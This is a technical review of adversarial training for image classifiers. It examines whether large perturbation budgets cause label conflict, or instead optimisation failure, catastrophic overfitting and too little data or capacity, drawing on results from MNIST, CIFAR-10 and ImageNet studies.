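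Alignment can also rise without a matching gain in robustness. Bigolin Lanfredi and colleagues trained some networks with a penalty that rewards alignment, much as Ganz and colleagues later did. On MNIST, their alignment was 0.592, more than three times that of the adversarially trained networks. But an ℓ∞ attack of about 0.16, on a pixel scale of 0 to 1, was enough to make them misclassify half the test images, compared with about 0.28 for the adversarially trained networks.

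### MNIST gradients past the point of label conflict

Shaeiri and colleagues examined gradients beyond the budget at which label conflict becomes common. They compared a network trained on MNIST at an ℓ∞ budget of 0.3 with the same network after further training at 0.4. Tramèr and colleagues found that people can redraw most digits as another digit within a budget of 0.4.

For two test digits, Shaeiri and colleagues plotted the gradient of the loss with respect to each pixel, which shows where a small change would do the most harm. The gradient was more compact and more concentrated on the digit in the network trained at 0.4 than in the other network. They then attacked both networks with a budget of 0.45. Both attacks acted to hide the digit, but the attack on the network trained at 0.4 erased it more precisely. Their explanation is that a larger budget rules out more of the patterns that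 people do not use, so the network has to rely more on the strokes.

This finding counts against the suspicion, because the gradients became easier to interpret in the range where they should have become harder. Accuracy on unaltered digits also stayed at 98%. However, the evidence is thin, because it consists of two digits judged by eye, from a dataset in which every class is a bright shape on a black background.

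With a budget of 0.45, an attack can darken a white stroke from 1 to 0.55 and brighten the black around it from 0 to 0.45, which leaves very little contrast. The most effective perturbation for hiding a digit is therefore close to a negative of that digit. A gradient in the shape of the digit shows that the network's answer depends on the strokes, but it does not show that the network would change its answer to 5 if a 3 were redrawn as a 5. Tramèr and colleagues tested a network with guaranteed robustness at 0.4, and it mostly failed to recognise the new digits when people had redrawn the images by hand. This is compatible with a digit-shaped gradient, because a network can use the right pixels near the original image and still give the wrong label after larger changes within the budget.

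Shaeiri and colleagues show a similarly legible attack on a network trained with a budget of 0.5, which is large enough for a perfect attack to turn every digit into the same grey square. Stronger attacks showed that most of this network's apparent robustness came from a weak training attack, which had not found the grey square. We can therefore infer little from its legible gradients about what training at a true budget of 0.5 would produce.

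### Transfer to other datasets

Features can be useful even if people can't easily recognise them. A common test of usefulness is transfer learning, in which researchers train a network on one dataset and reuse it on another. In the stricter version, they replace the network's last layer with a new linear layer and train only that layer on the new images, so the classifier has to rely on features the network already has.

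Salman, Ilyas and colleagues (2020), in *Do Adversarially Robust ImageNet Models Transfer Better?*, tested how well ImageNet networks transfer to 12 other datasets, including aircraft, cars, flowers, pets and food. They trained networks at nine ℓ2 budgets from 0.01 to 5 and at five ℓ∞ budgets from 0.5/255 to 8/255. For each dataset, they compared the best ordinary network with the best ℓ2-robust one. They searched for the best ℓ2 budget using one set of random seeds and measured accuracy with another, to avoid rewarding a lucky run.

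When Salman and colleagues kept the features frozen, the best robust network matched or beat the best ordinary one on all 12 datasets. Accuracy on CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes, was 60.1% with the ordinary network and 81.2% with the robust one. It rose from 38.5% to 44.2% on the aircraft dataset and barely changed on pets, from 91.9% to 92.1%. When they retrained the whole network on each new dataset, the gains shrank to at most about 3 points.

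These comparisons use the best budget found in a search, so they show that some budget helps, but not that a large one does. The best ℓ2 budget was 3 for CIFAR-10 and 1 for CIFAR-100, but about ten times smaller for most of the other datasets. Salman and colleagues give the full curves for ℓ∞ budgets on the two CIFAR datasets. The table shows the results with frozen features for ResNet-18 and the larger ResNet-50.

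| ℓ∞ training budget | ResNet-18: ImageNet | ResNet-18: CIFAR-10 | ResNet-18: CIFAR-100 | ResNet-50: ImageNet | ResNet-50: CIFAR-10 | ResNet-50: CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 69.8% | 75.0% | 53.9% | 75.8% | 78.2% | 55.6% |
| 0.5/255 | 66.1% | 87.1% | 68.5% | 73.7% | 90.6% | 72.9% |
| 1/255 | 63.5% | 89.0% | 70.8% | 72.1% | 91.5% | 74.2% |
| 2/255 | 59.6% | 89.1% | 72.0% | 69.1% | 92.7% | 76.2% |
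| 4/255 | 52.5% | 90.6% | 72.2% | 63.9% | 93.4% | 77.2% |
| 8/255 | 42.1% | 89.2% | 69.8% | 54.5% | 93.7% | 76.7% |

ImageNet accuracy falls with each increase in the perturbation budget, and at 8/255 both networks have lost more than 20 points. Over the same range, their features become much more useful for CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. Lower accuracy on the training task therefore doesn't reliably indicate worse features.

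Most of the improvement comes when the budget first rises from 0 to 0.5/255. The curves then rise slowly, and three of the four peak at 4/255. The fourth, for ResNet-50 on CIFAR-10, is still rising at 8/255. Any drop after the peak is small. ResNet-18 on CIFAR-100 loses 2.4 points between 4/255 and 8/255 but remains almost 16 points above the ordinary network. We would expect a peak like this if too large a budget made the learned concepts less meaningful, but several other explanations would also account for it.

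Salman and colleagues suggest that the peak depends on how fine the differences between the new classes are. Suppose two classes differ only in the brightness of one pixel, by an amount δ. An ordinary network could tell them apart however small δ is, but a network trained to ignore every change up to ε treats them as the same class when δ is smaller than ε. Such small details may matter more for telling one type of aircraft from another than for telling a cat from a truck.

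Salman and colleagues tested this by shrinking the images in all 12 datasets to 32 by 32 pixels, the size of CIFAR-10 images, and then enlarging them again, which blurs away fine detail. The curves for the other datasets became almost the same as the CIFAR curves, so larger budgets worked best for them too. They regard this as support for their explanation, though not as proof.

The result also suggests that label conflict did not determine the best budget. Both experiments used the same ImageNet networks, so any damage from wrong labels during training was the same in both, yet blurring the new datasets moved the best budget considerably. A more likely reason for the early peaks is that robust networks drop fine details that are real and useful. Losing those details makes their features less useful for some tasks, but it does not make a class such as "cat" less meaningful.

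Raising the budget also lowers ImageNet accuracy, which hurts transfer. Salman and colleagues trained networks of six further designs at an ℓ2 budget of 3, this time retraining all the weights for the new task. The networks with higher ImageNet accuracy transferred better, with CIFAR-10 accuracy ranging from 96.0% for the least accurate on ImageNet to 98.7% for the most accurate. Transfer peaks at the budget where the harm from lower ImageNet accuracy balances the other benefit of a larger budget. A better training method or a larger network could then move the peak to a higher budget.

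None of these networks was trained with a budget clearly large enough to cause label conflict. The largest ℓ2 budget, 5, is about a quarter the size of the change that turned the goldfinch into a pineapple. The largest ℓ∞ budget is twice the usual value for ImageNet.

### Corrupted images

Another test of useful features is whether a network can still classify images that are noisy, blurred, foggy or badly compressed. People do this easily, and such corruptions, unlike adversarial perturbations, aren't designed to fool a particular network. *Does Robustness on ImageNet Transfer to Downstream Tasks?* (Yamada and Otani, 2022) tested four of Salman and colleagues' published ResNet-50 networks, trained with ℓ2 budgets of 0.1, 1, 3 and 5, on 15 kinds of corruption.

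On corrupted ImageNet images, the network trained at 0.1 did best, and performance fell over the whole range as the budget grew. Accuracy on clean ImageNet images also fell, from 74.8% at 0.1 to 56.1% at 5. Yamada and Otani report the corruption results as a relative drop, the share of its clean accuracy that a network loses, so the networks with larger budgets did worse even after allowing for their lower clean accuracy.

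The order changed when they retrained the networks for two other tasks, finding objects in photographs and labelling each pixel with the kind of object it belongs to. The networks trained with larger budgets still performed worse on clean images, but the network trained at 0.1 now had the largest relative drop under corruption on both tasks.

A relative drop can make a weak network look good. If one network's score falls from 40 to 24 and another's falls from 30 to 21, the first loses 40% and the second 30%, but the first still scores higher on corrupted images. Retraining also changed every weight, so the final networks may have kept little of what they learned on ImageNet. Yamada and Otani conclude that adversarial training on ImageNet does not help a network stay robust to corruption on a new task.

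The ImageNet result is the clearest case here of usefulness falling as the budget grows. Label conflict is unlikely to explain the fall, because it had already begun between budgets of 0.1 and 1, and an ℓ2 change of 1 is less than 1% of the typical distance between two ImageNet photographs. Robust networks seem to lose something that helps with corrupted images well before the budget is large enough that the perturbation balls are likely to contain many images of other classes.

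### Perceptual manifolds

All of these tests start from real photographs. A learned concept also includes every other input that the network would accept, and Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026), in *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment*, tried to measure that whole set. They define a network's perceptual manifold for a class c as

{ x in [0, 1]ᴰ with p(c | x) > 0.9 }

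Here D is the number of pixel values (3,072 for CIFAR-10), and p(c | x) is the probability that the network assigns to class c. The perceptual manifold for "cat" is the set of all images that the network classifies as a cat with more than 90% confidence, whether or not a person would see a cat in them.

Nobody can list such a set, so Salvatore and colleagues sampled it. They started from noise, drawing each pixel value at random between 0 and 1. They then repeatedly changed the pixels in the direction that raises the log-probability of "cat", clipping values to that range, until the network's confidence passed 90%. They kept the resulting image and started again from new noise, collecting up to a million images.

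To describe how varied these images are, they used the participation ratio:

d = (λ₁ + λ₂ + … + λ_D)² / (λ₁² + λ₂² + … + λ_D²)

The λs are the variances of the samples along their principal directions, which are perpendicular and come from the covariance matrix. If the samples vary equally in three directions and not at all in the others, d is 3. If the three variances are 8, 1 and 1, d is 100/66, or about 1.5, because most of the variation lies in one direction. So d measures how many directions the samples vary in substantially, up to a maximum of D.

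The participation ratio was about 3,060 out of a possible 3,072 for an ordinary CIFAR-10 network with 94.8% clean accuracy, and about 10 for the real photographs in a class. Across 18 published networks, the ratio fell as robust accuracy rose, but even the most robust networks averaged about 250. A second method, which estimates dimension from the distances between neighbouring samples, gave a similar ranking.

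Salvatore and colleagues use these numbers to explain adversarial examples. Two random points in the space of CIFAR-10 images have an expected squared distance of 512, because each of the 3,072 pixel values contributes 1/6. If the accepted images form a set that extends widely in d directions, a random image does not have to move in those directions to reach it, so the expected squared distance is only about (3,072 − d)/6. When d is close to 3,072, almost any image has a "cat" nearby. In their measurements, the squared distance from noise to the accepted set was close to zero for the networks with the highest participation ratios and about 600 for those with the lowest.

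The appearance of the sampled images is the most direct evidence of how meaningful the features are. The table describes samples from four of the networks. Each participation ratio is for a single class, except the ordinary network's.

| Robust accuracy at 8/255 | Participation ratio | Recognisable samples |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | about 3,060 on average | None |
| 43.2% | 1,397 (dog) to 3,016 (frog) | None |
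| 60.0% | 307 (dog) and 289 (horse) | Dog and horse |
| 71.1% | 140 (horse), 133 (dog) and 80 (deer) | Horse, dog and deer |

Recognisable animals appeared only in the classes with the lowest participation ratios, and only in the more robust networks. Perhaps most surprisingly, the network with 43.2% robust accuracy withstands many attacks at the usual budget, but the images it classifies with confidence still look like noise. The same pattern held on ImageNet, where samples from the most robust networks began to show textures and parts of objects.

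Even in these networks, the sampled images bore only a limited resemblance to real ones. Salvatore and colleagues compared the directions in which the sampled images varied most with those in which real photographs vary most. In the most robust networks, the two sets of directions agreed only slightly better than chance.

### What the dimension measures

The figure of 3,060 for the ordinary network depends on where the sampling starts, and is almost exactly what the starting noise would give if left unchanged. Pure noise varies equally in every direction, so its true participation ratio is the number of dimensions, D, which is 3,072 here. Estimated from N samples, the ratio is slightly lower, about D/(1 + D/N), which is 3,063 for a million samples. The same formula gives about 131,000 for ImageNet, where Salvatore and colleagues found just over 130,000 for an ordinary network.

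This agrees with the near-zero distances. An ordinary network confidently calls noise a cat after a change so small that the samples are still essentially the noise they started from. That is a striking fact about the network's concept of a cat, but it also means that the participation ratio and the distance largely measure the same thing, which is how far the noise has to move. Salvatore and colleagues repeated the distance measurement for trucks, starting from photographs of other classes, and found slightly smaller distances that followed the same pattern.

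A low dimension also does not guarantee meaning. A network that accepted only minor variations of one abstract pattern as a cat would have a very low participation ratio. And a meaningful class can have a high dimension. Salvatore and colleagues also studied CLIP, a model that scores how well an image matches a piece of text, and found that images matching "a photo of a bedroom" had about the same participation ratio as images matching a string of random letters. How the samples look is therefore better evidence than the dimension alone, but the published judgements of their appearance come from the researchers, not a panel of raters.

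The 90% threshold makes it hard to compare budgets because it selects typical members of a class in an ordinary network but extreme ones in a robust network. Robust networks are typically only 60% to 70% confident about the test photographs they label correctly, so a typical photograph of a cat falls outside the network's perceptual manifold for "cat". Ordinary networks are often more than 95% confident, so most photographs they label correctly fall inside the manifold for their class.

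The earlier example with one Gaussian feature, where the best score for a value x is 2(1 − ε)x, shows how large this effect can be. The classifier reaches 90% confidence when the score equals ln 9, or about 2.2. Without an attack during training, this corresponds to x = 1.1, and about 46% of the positive examples lie beyond that point. With a training budget of 0.5, it corresponds to x = 2.2, and only about 12% lie beyond it. A study with a fixed threshold would therefore find that the accepted set had shrunk and moved further away, even though the two classifiers agree on the label of every example.

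The 90% confidence threshold could be impossible to reach at large budgets. Salvatore and colleagues failed to reach it for one class in each of two robust networks, including the one from Bartoldson and colleagues, and a classifier trained at 32/255 may be much less confident than either. Setting a separate threshold for each network would be fairer, for example at its median confidence on correctly labelled photographs.

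The larger gap is that the study does not vary the training budget. Salvatore and colleagues rank the 18 networks by robust accuracy at 8/255, but the networks also differ in design, training data and training method. A network can rank higher because it had more data or more capacity at the same budget. The trend therefore shows that networks that better resist attacks of 8/255 have more selective concepts, but it does not show what happens when the training budget is too large.

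For such networks, the trend and the geometry lead to opposite predictions. In the experiments by Ding and colleagues, a network trained at 24/255 was less accurate under attacks of 8/255 than one trained at 8/255. If the dimension of the accepted sets depends on robust accuracy at 8/255, the sets of the network trained at 24/255 should have a higher dimension and look more like noise. But that network was also trained to resist larger changes, so noise should have to change more before the network accepts it as a cat, which would lower the dimension. Sampling both networks, with thresholds matched to their confidence, would test which prediction is right. Showing the samples to people would then test whether the cats from the network trained at 24/255 are easier or harder to recognise.

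## When training fails to converge at large budgets

A network trained at 24/255 or 32/255 can have poor features simply because training got stuck before it reached good weights.

### Warm starts

In 2020, Shaeiri and colleagues found that PGD training from random weights barely reduced the loss on attacked training images at budgets above about 0.35 on MNIST and 16/255 on CIFAR-10. Because this loss was measured on training images, poor generalisation to new images cannot explain the result.

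For MNIST at a budget of 0.4, they then tried another way of drawing the initial random weights, two optimisers with learning rates from 0.001 to 0.1, batches of 16 to 10,000 images, several versions of the PGD attack, and a ResNet-18 in place of their small network. None of these changes made training work. Training with a one-step attack appeared to succeed, but only because the network's gradients were a poor guide for the attack.

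Training at a large budget worked when it started from a network already robust at a smaller one. Shaeiri and colleagues trained a network robust at 0.3 for five more epochs at 0.4, and the loss fell quickly. The same method worked from 0.35 to 0.45 on MNIST, and from 8/255 to both 16/255 and 32/255 on CIFAR-10. Starting from an ordinarily trained network did not help.

The warm-started MNIST network reached an accuracy of 98% on clean images, 94% under attacks of 0.3 and 90% under attacks of 0.4. A network trained only at 0.3 also had 98% clean accuracy, but its accuracy fell to 15% under attacks of 0.4. Raising the budget from zero by 0.01 per epoch worked about as well as the warm start on MNIST, but similar schedules failed on CIFAR-10. The table gives the CIFAR-10 results under a 200-step PGD attack.

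| Training budget | Clean accuracy | Accuracy at 8/255 | Accuracy at 16/255 | Accuracy at 32/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8/255 only | 87% | 53% | 18% | 1% |
| 8/255, then 16/255 | 75% | 56% | 32% | 10% |
| 8/255, then 32/255 | 33% | 28% | 24% | 16% |

The warm start tests the suspicion directly because it changes only the starting point. If conflicting labels had kept the loss high at 0.4, it would have stayed high after the warm start too. It did not, so the original failure at 0.4 was due to optimisation.

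The budget at which training stalls also depends on the procedure. Andriushchenko and Flammarion (2020), in *Understanding and Improving Fast Adversarial Training*, trained a ResNet-18 from random weights at 16/255 with a ten-step attack and reached 60.3% clean and 33.2% robust accuracy. *Perturbation-Induced Linearization* (2026) reports 60.2% clean accuracy at 16/255 with a seven-step attack. So training at 16/255 does not require a warm start. The warm-started network in the table kept about 15 points more clean accuracy, but it was larger, and five epochs may have been too few for it to lose everything it had learned at 8/255.

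### What a lower loss leaves open

A low loss does not show that the original labels still fit the attacked images. A theorem by Shaeiri and colleagues illustrates this for images in which every pixel is either black or white. If the ℓ∞ budget is less than half the pixel range, rounding each attacked pixel to the nearer of black and white restores the original image exactly, so the best robust classifier loses no accuracy.

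MNIST digits are nearly black and white, which helps explain why so much signal remains at a budget of 0.4. But a classifier that rounds the pixels would have a low loss and still mislabel the redrawn digits from Tramèr and colleagues' experiment.

The same reservation applies to CIFAR-10 at 32/255, where Addepalli and colleagues found that attacks often change the label a person would give. The warm start found weights that fit the original labels better than the weights found earlier, but this does not show whether the network recognised what remained of the frog or learned to label some images that look like deer as frogs.

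A warm start may also protect a network from damage that longer training would cause. Shaeiri and colleagues measured the loss at the smaller budget along the straight line from the starting weights to the final ones, and it stayed low throughout. The network therefore seems to have stayed in a region of weights that were already robust at the smaller budget. Their plots suggest that the weights had nearly stopped changing after five epochs, but the researchers did not compare this with a much longer run.

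Their experiment at 0.5 is a useful control because a perfect attack at that budget can turn every digit grey. The warm-started network had 80% accuracy under the attack used in training, 30% under a stronger one and 14% to 20% under the strongest. Retraining with more and smaller attack steps doubled the final training loss, from 0.6 to 1.2. A better attack thus showed that the apparent success at 0.5 was false, whereas the network trained at 0.4 kept its accuracy under every stronger attack they tried.

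### A constant output as an early trap

Training may stall because a network starts out close to a constant classifier, which gives the same output for every image, and a large budget makes it harder to leave that state. Liu, Salzmann and colleagues (2020) proved in *On the Loss Landscape of Adversarial Training* that, for linear classifiers above some budget, the lowest possible loss is at zero weights, where the classifier is constant.

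They illustrate the effect with a single input x = 1, a single weight θ and the loss log(1 + exp(θx)), which falls as θ becomes more negative. With a budget of ε, the attack can move x anywhere between 1 − ε and 1 + ε. The slope of the loss at θ = 0 is then

(1 − ε)/2 on the negative side, and (1 + ε)/2 on the positive side

Without an attack, the loss has a slope of 0.5 on both sides of zero, and training moves θ in the negative direction. At ε = 0.6, the slope on the negative side is only 0.2, so training still moves θ away from zero, but more slowly. At ε = 1.2, that slope is −0.1, so the loss rises in both directions and training no longer moves θ away from zero.

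The theorem does not cover deep networks, whose best weights need not be zero at such budgets. But their random initial weights are usually small, and Liu and colleagues found that larger budgets made it harder for training to move away from poor initial weights. Some runs ended with a constant classifier. A warm start avoids this by starting from a network that already separates the classes. Liu and colleagues instead raised the budget gradually at the start of training and then varied it in cycles, which improved robust accuracy and made the result less sensitive to the learning rate.

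Andriushchenko and Flammarion trained five networks on SVHN, a dataset of house numbers, at a budget of 12/255, using a fast method that updates the weights at every attack step. All five ended up giving every image the same label, with 18.5% accuracy, even though the budget rose gradually during the first epochs. Training with a ten-step attack at the same budget reached 84.5% clean and 38.3% robust accuracy, so the fast method's failure doesn't show that 12/255 destroys the classes in SVHN.

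### Where the training path changes

Adversarial training starts to behave differently from ordinary training at budgets far smaller than those at which it fails. *Phase Transition from Clean Training to Adversarial Training* (Xing, Song and Cheng, 2022) locates this change using a critical budget ε*, the largest budget at which the adversarial training loss is no higher than the clean test loss of an ordinarily trained network.

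On CIFAR-10, that clean test loss was 0.184. The adversarial training loss was 0.180 at 0.5/255, 0.215 at 1/255 and 0.341 at 2/255, so ε* is about 0.5/255. On SVHN, ε* was 4.9/255, and on MNIST it was 48/255, or about 0.19. All three values are below the usual budgets.

To see what changes at ε*, Xing and colleagues looked for a path of low clean loss between the weights of an ordinary network and those of a robust one. At 0.5/255, most of the path had low loss. At 2/255 and 8/255, the low-loss region shifted towards the ordinary network and no longer included the robust one. This may be why ordinary networks were poor starting points for Shaeiri and colleagues.

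For linear regression, Xing and colleagues proved that the change occurs at an ℓ2 budget of order √(d/n), where d is the number of features and n is the number of examples. Ordinary and adversarial training follow nearly the same path when the budget is far below this level. If the budget is far above it and there are many features relative to examples, the best adversarial weights shrink to zero and the model makes the same prediction for every input.

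For image networks, crossing ε* is not in itself a failure. Accuracy under attacks equal to the training budget declines smoothly, from 89.8% at 0.5/255 to 87.2% at 1/255 and 81.0% at 2/255, with no sudden drop at the transition. Margins do not necessarily shrink either, since the correctly labelled images in Ding and colleagues' networks had larger margins at much higher training budgets. Label conflict cannot explain the change of path, because an attack of 0.5/255 moves each pixel by half a grey level. ε* also falls from 3.3/255 to 0.5/255 when the number of CIFAR-10 training images rises from 10,000 to 50,000, partly because the ordinary network's test loss falls. ε* is therefore not a suitable upper limit on safe budgets, and Xing and colleagues do not recommend using it as one.

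### Updates that never settle

Training can also cycle instead of converging. In *Nash Equilibria and Pitfalls of Adversarial Training in Adversarial Robustness Games*, Balcan, Pukdee and colleagues (2022) treat it as a game in which an attacker finds the worst perturbation for the current linear classifier, and a defender then fits the best classifier to the perturbed data.

Suppose a weak feature has mean 0.1 in the positive class and −0.1 in the negative class, and the budget is 0.3. If the feature's weight is positive, the attack moves the positive class's mean to −0.2, so training makes the weight negative. The attack then moves the mean to 0.4 instead, so training makes the weight positive again. Balcan and colleagues proved that the classifier never converges if there are enough such features and the penalty on large weights (regularisation) is strong enough.

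A stable solution exists in which the attack moves the mean of every weak feature to exactly zero and the defender, who gains nothing from those features, gives them zero weight. Balcan and colleagues proved that this robust classifier is the only one at which neither side can improve, and that minimising the worst-case loss directly finds it. On synthetic data, alternating updates instead produced classifiers with perfect clean accuracy and zero robust accuracy. The weak features helped on clean data because their positive weights were larger than their negative ones.

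In the theorem, the defender can refit the classifier completely after each attack, but real training takes one small step at a time. Single steps can also make weights oscillate, as they did in Hayes's linear classifiers. *Adversarial Training with Large Step Sizes* (Feng and Paudice, 2026) proves that for any ℓ∞ budget and any number of gradient descent steps, there is a dataset on which the loss is still well above its minimum when training stops. This happens even though a linear classifier can label every point in every ball correctly, so conflicting labels aren't the cause. On such datasets the loss also rises again infinitely often, whereas in ordinary training it eventually falls at every step.

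On any one dataset of this kind, the classifier slowly approaches the direction with the largest robust margin. In a two-point example by Feng and Paudice, the distance from that direction shrinks like (ln ln t)/(ln t) after t steps. By this formula, the classifier is still about 11° away after a million steps and 8° away after a billion. A high training loss at the end of a run is therefore weak evidence that no better classifier exists.

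### Catastrophic overfitting

Training fails most dramatically when it uses a one-step attack to save time. An attack such as FGSM finds the highest-loss point in the perturbation ball if the loss is linear there, but can miss it badly if the loss is curved.

Andriushchenko and Flammarion tracked a one-step adversarial training run on CIFAR-10 with a budget of 8/255. Around epoch 23, accuracy under a PGD attack dropped from 40.1% to zero within one epoch, while accuracy under the one-step attack jumped from 43.5% to 86.7%. The cosine between the gradient at an image and the gradient at a random point within the perturbation budget of that image fell from 0.95 to 0.05. The network had become so curved that the one-step attack no longer found harmful changes, and training therefore stopped teaching the network to resist them.

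In a tiny network with four filters, the failure could be traced to one filter, which had turned into an edge detector that amplifies noise. Setting this filter to zero raised the cosine from 0.08 to 0.71.

Gui, Jiang and colleagues (2024), in *Improving Fast Adversarial Training Paradigm*, found that training attacks can even help the network classify images correctly. When the network misclassified a training image after the collapse, the attack usually changed the prediction to the correct label. Gui and colleagues call this label flipping. It is unrelated to label conflict, because the network's prediction changes while the image can still look the same to a person.

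Larger budgets make the collapse more likely because the loss can curve more within a larger ball. Starting the attack at a random point raised the largest budget that worked from 6/255 to 9/255. In Andriushchenko and Flammarion's results, averaged over five runs, the outcome at 16/255 depended heavily on the training attack. Their method, GradAlign, penalizes gradients that point in different directions within a ball.

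| Training attack at 16/255 | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy at 16/255 |
|---|---|---|
| One step | 73.8% | 0.0% |
| One step from a random point | 72.2% | 0.0% |
| Two steps | 68.7% | 9.9% |
| One step with GradAlign | 58.5% | 28.9% |
| Ten steps | 60.3% | 33.2% |

The networks that collapsed have the highest clean accuracy, because they have in effect stopped training against strong attacks. *SORA* reports a similar case from 2026. With a fast method called MultiGrad, raising the budget from 12/255 to 16/255 reduced robust accuracy from 36.7% to zero, but clean accuracy alone would not have revealed the failure, because it rose slightly, from 73.5% to 74.9%.

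### Separating these failures from label conflict

Label conflict should lower accuracy more gradually, as more perturbation balls contain images of other classes. The table compares the expected signs. A "strong attack" here means AutoAttack or PGD with many steps.

| Cause | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under a strong attack | Margins | What should help at the same budget |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constant output | Share of the predicted class | The same | Unlimited for the predicted class, zero for the others | Warm start or gradually rising budget |
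| Cycling updates | Can stay high | Can be zero | Below ε for most images, changing between checkpoints | Minimising the worst-case loss directly |
| Catastrophic overfitting | Stays high or rises | Falls suddenly to near zero | Below ε for nearly all images, though a one-step attack may suggest otherwise | More attack steps or GradAlign |
| Label conflict | Falls gradually | Limited by the number of conflicts | Can stay large for images still labelled correctly | None of these |

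The last column matters most because accuracies and margins alone can be ambiguous. For example, clean and robust accuracy are both low in a network that has only partly moved away from constant predictions, and also in one trained on many conflicting labels. If another training procedure finds weights with a lower worst-case loss at the same budget, the first run had not reached the minimum. A failed search is only weak evidence that it had, since the next procedure might succeed.

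Better training procedures have so far had only modest results at the largest CIFAR-10 budgets. At 24/255, one-step training with GradAlign reached 41.8% clean and 17.1% robust accuracy, while Ding and colleagues' gradually rising budget reached 58.4% and 9.7%. The networks and test attacks differed, but the gap of almost 17 points in clean accuracy suggests that neither result is due to the budget alone. At 32/255, GradAlign reached 23.1% clean and 12.9% robust accuracy, compared with 33% and 16% for the warm start.

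None of these networks shows signs of constant output or sudden collapse. Their robust accuracy at 32/255 is still only a few percentage points better than guessing, which is what many conflicting labels would produce. Too few training images or too little capacity could also produce this result.

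## Too little data or capacity for the budget

Even when optimisation succeeds, a network that resists attacks on its training images may not resist them on new images. *Adversarially Robust Generalization Requires More Data* (Schmidt, Santurkar and colleagues, 2018) describes a CIFAR-10 network that correctly classified nearly all attacked training images but only 47% of attacked test images. Its accuracy on clean test images was about 87%.

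Training with a larger budget may therefore require more examples and a larger network. If researchers raise the budget without increasing either, the learned concepts could get worse even when no perturbation within the budget changes an image's true class.

### How much data a larger budget needs

Schmidt and colleagues calculated how much training data robustness requires for two Gaussian classes with means θ and −θ. Each of the d features has a mean of typical size 1 and noise with a standard deviation proportional to d^¼. The classifier's weights are the average of n training examples, with the signs of examples from the −θ class reversed.

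Because of the noise, each weight is off by about d^¼/√n. An ℓ∞ attack again lowers the score by ε times the sum of the absolute weights. When the errors are larger than the true values, this sum is about d · d^¼/√n, while a typical example has a score of about d. Ignoring constants, the classifier withstands the attack if

ε · d · d^¼/√n < d, which means n > ε²√d

The number of examples needed for robust accuracy grows with the square of the budget, so doubling the budget requires four times as many. A single example is enough for 99% clean accuracy. Schmidt and colleagues also proved that no learning algorithm can succeed with far fewer examples, since robust accuracy is close to guessing with fewer than about ε²√d/log d of them, where ε is the budget and d is the input dimension.

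Label conflict does not cause this result. The calculation covers budgets up to 0.25, while the class means differ by about 2 in a typical feature. The same simple classifier also reaches 99% robust accuracy when trained on enough examples.

The number of training examples needed for robustness also depends on the kind of data. If every feature takes one of two values, as in black-and-white images, rounding undoes the attack and one example is again enough. Adding a rounding step to MNIST networks greatly reduced the number of images they needed. On SVHN, clean accuracy levelled off with fewer training images than robust accuracy did.

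### Weights that tilt towards noise

With few training examples, a larger training budget can make a classifier steadily less robust. Clarysse, Hörrmann and Yang proved this for a linear classifier in *Why adversarial training can hurt robust accuracy* (2022). In their model, one coordinate is the signal, which is r/2 for positive examples and −r/2 for negative ones. The others are Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ. The attack can change only the signal, by less than r/2, so it never changes the true class. A classifier that used only the signal would classify correctly under every such attack.

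When there are fewer examples than noise coordinates, however, the noise alone can separate the training set. Some weighted sum of noise coordinates happens to be positive for every positive example and negative for every negative one. Let γ be the largest margin that such a sum achieves on the training examples. Training to convergence finds the classifier with the largest ℓ2 margin under attack, which combines the two directions in the ratio

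signal weight : noise weight = (r/2 − ε) : γ

The attack moves the training examples closer together along the signal but leaves their noise unchanged. A larger budget therefore makes the signal less useful for separating the examples, so the learned direction tilts towards the noise.

The table uses the formulas of Clarysse and colleagues for one of their synthetic settings, which has r = 12, σ = 1, 1,000 coordinates, 50 examples and a γ of about 4.5.

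| Training budget | Angle between learned and correct direction | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under an attack of 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 37° | nearly 100% | 99.6% |
| 2 | 48° | nearly 100% | 96% |
| 4 | 66° | 99.6% | 81% |
| 5 | 77° | 91% | 67% |

At a training budget of 5, the weights are mostly noise, although every training label is correct. More data would fix this. With 500 examples, γ falls to about 1.4, and a classifier trained at a budget of 4 would be more than 99% accurate under an attack of the same size.

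The proof covers attacks on the signal coordinate and small ℓ1 attacks, which limit the total size of the changes and do the most harm by changing a single coordinate. It does not cover the usual ℓ∞ attacks, which also change the noise coordinates and so penalise a classifier for spreading its weight over hundreds of them.

### Birds, masks and hand gestures

Clarysse and colleagues found the same effect in images. In one experiment, they pasted photographs of birds onto random landscapes and trained networks to tell waterbirds from land birds. The attack could brighten or darken only the bird, by up to 0.3 on a pixel scale from 0 to 1. With 20 training images, robust error rose as the training budget grew. Adversarial training did worse than ordinary training with fewer than about 200 images and better with more. With 20 images, stopping training early reduced the harm, but robust error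 was still 33.5% after adversarial training, compared with 29.1% after ordinary training.

On CIFAR-10, the attack blacked out a two-by-two-pixel square. With 500 training images, the attack could change 50% of a ResNet-34's predictions after ordinary training and 40% after adversarial training. But adversarial training raised clean error from 44% to 52%, so robust error rose from 64% to 66%. With enough images, adversarial training again did better than ordinary training.

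Searching more thoroughly for the worst square during training raised robust error even further. In catastrophic overfitting, by contrast, a stronger training attack solves the problem, so you can tell the two failures apart by changing the strength of the training attack.

In a third experiment, Clarysse and colleagues trained a linear classifier on 300 infrared photographs to distinguish a pointing finger from an L shape made with finger and thumb. A linear classifier has one weight per pixel, so displaying its weights as an image shows what it learned. Training against black squares 10 or 25 pixels wide produced weights with much more background noise than ordinary training did. Robust error on photographs of other people rose with the size of the square.

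The labels almost certainly remained correct, because a square 25 pixels wide covers less than 2% of the hand-gesture photographs. Noisy weights are therefore not enough to show label conflict, even though they look very much like a concept being lost as the budget grows. Clarysse and colleagues varied the number of training images for the birds and CIFAR-10 but not for the hand gestures, so it is only an inference that more photographs would make these weights less noisy.

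### Superposition

A network's capacity is harder to define than a dataset's size, because a layer can store more features than it has neurons. This is called superposition. Each feature corresponds to a direction in the layer's activations. A layer of 20 neurons has room for only 20 directions at right angles to one another, but it can store 100 features if their directions overlap and only a few features are active at a time.

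An attack can exploit the overlap by making small changes to many features at once. If 50 features each overlap with a target feature by 0.1, raising each of them by 0.1 changes the target by 0.5. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition* (Gorton and Lewis, 2025) argues that this is at least one cause of adversarial examples and may be the main one. If so, a robust network would have to reduce the overlap, which leaves room for fewer features. This would explain why a network of fixed size becomes less accurate as it becomes more robust.

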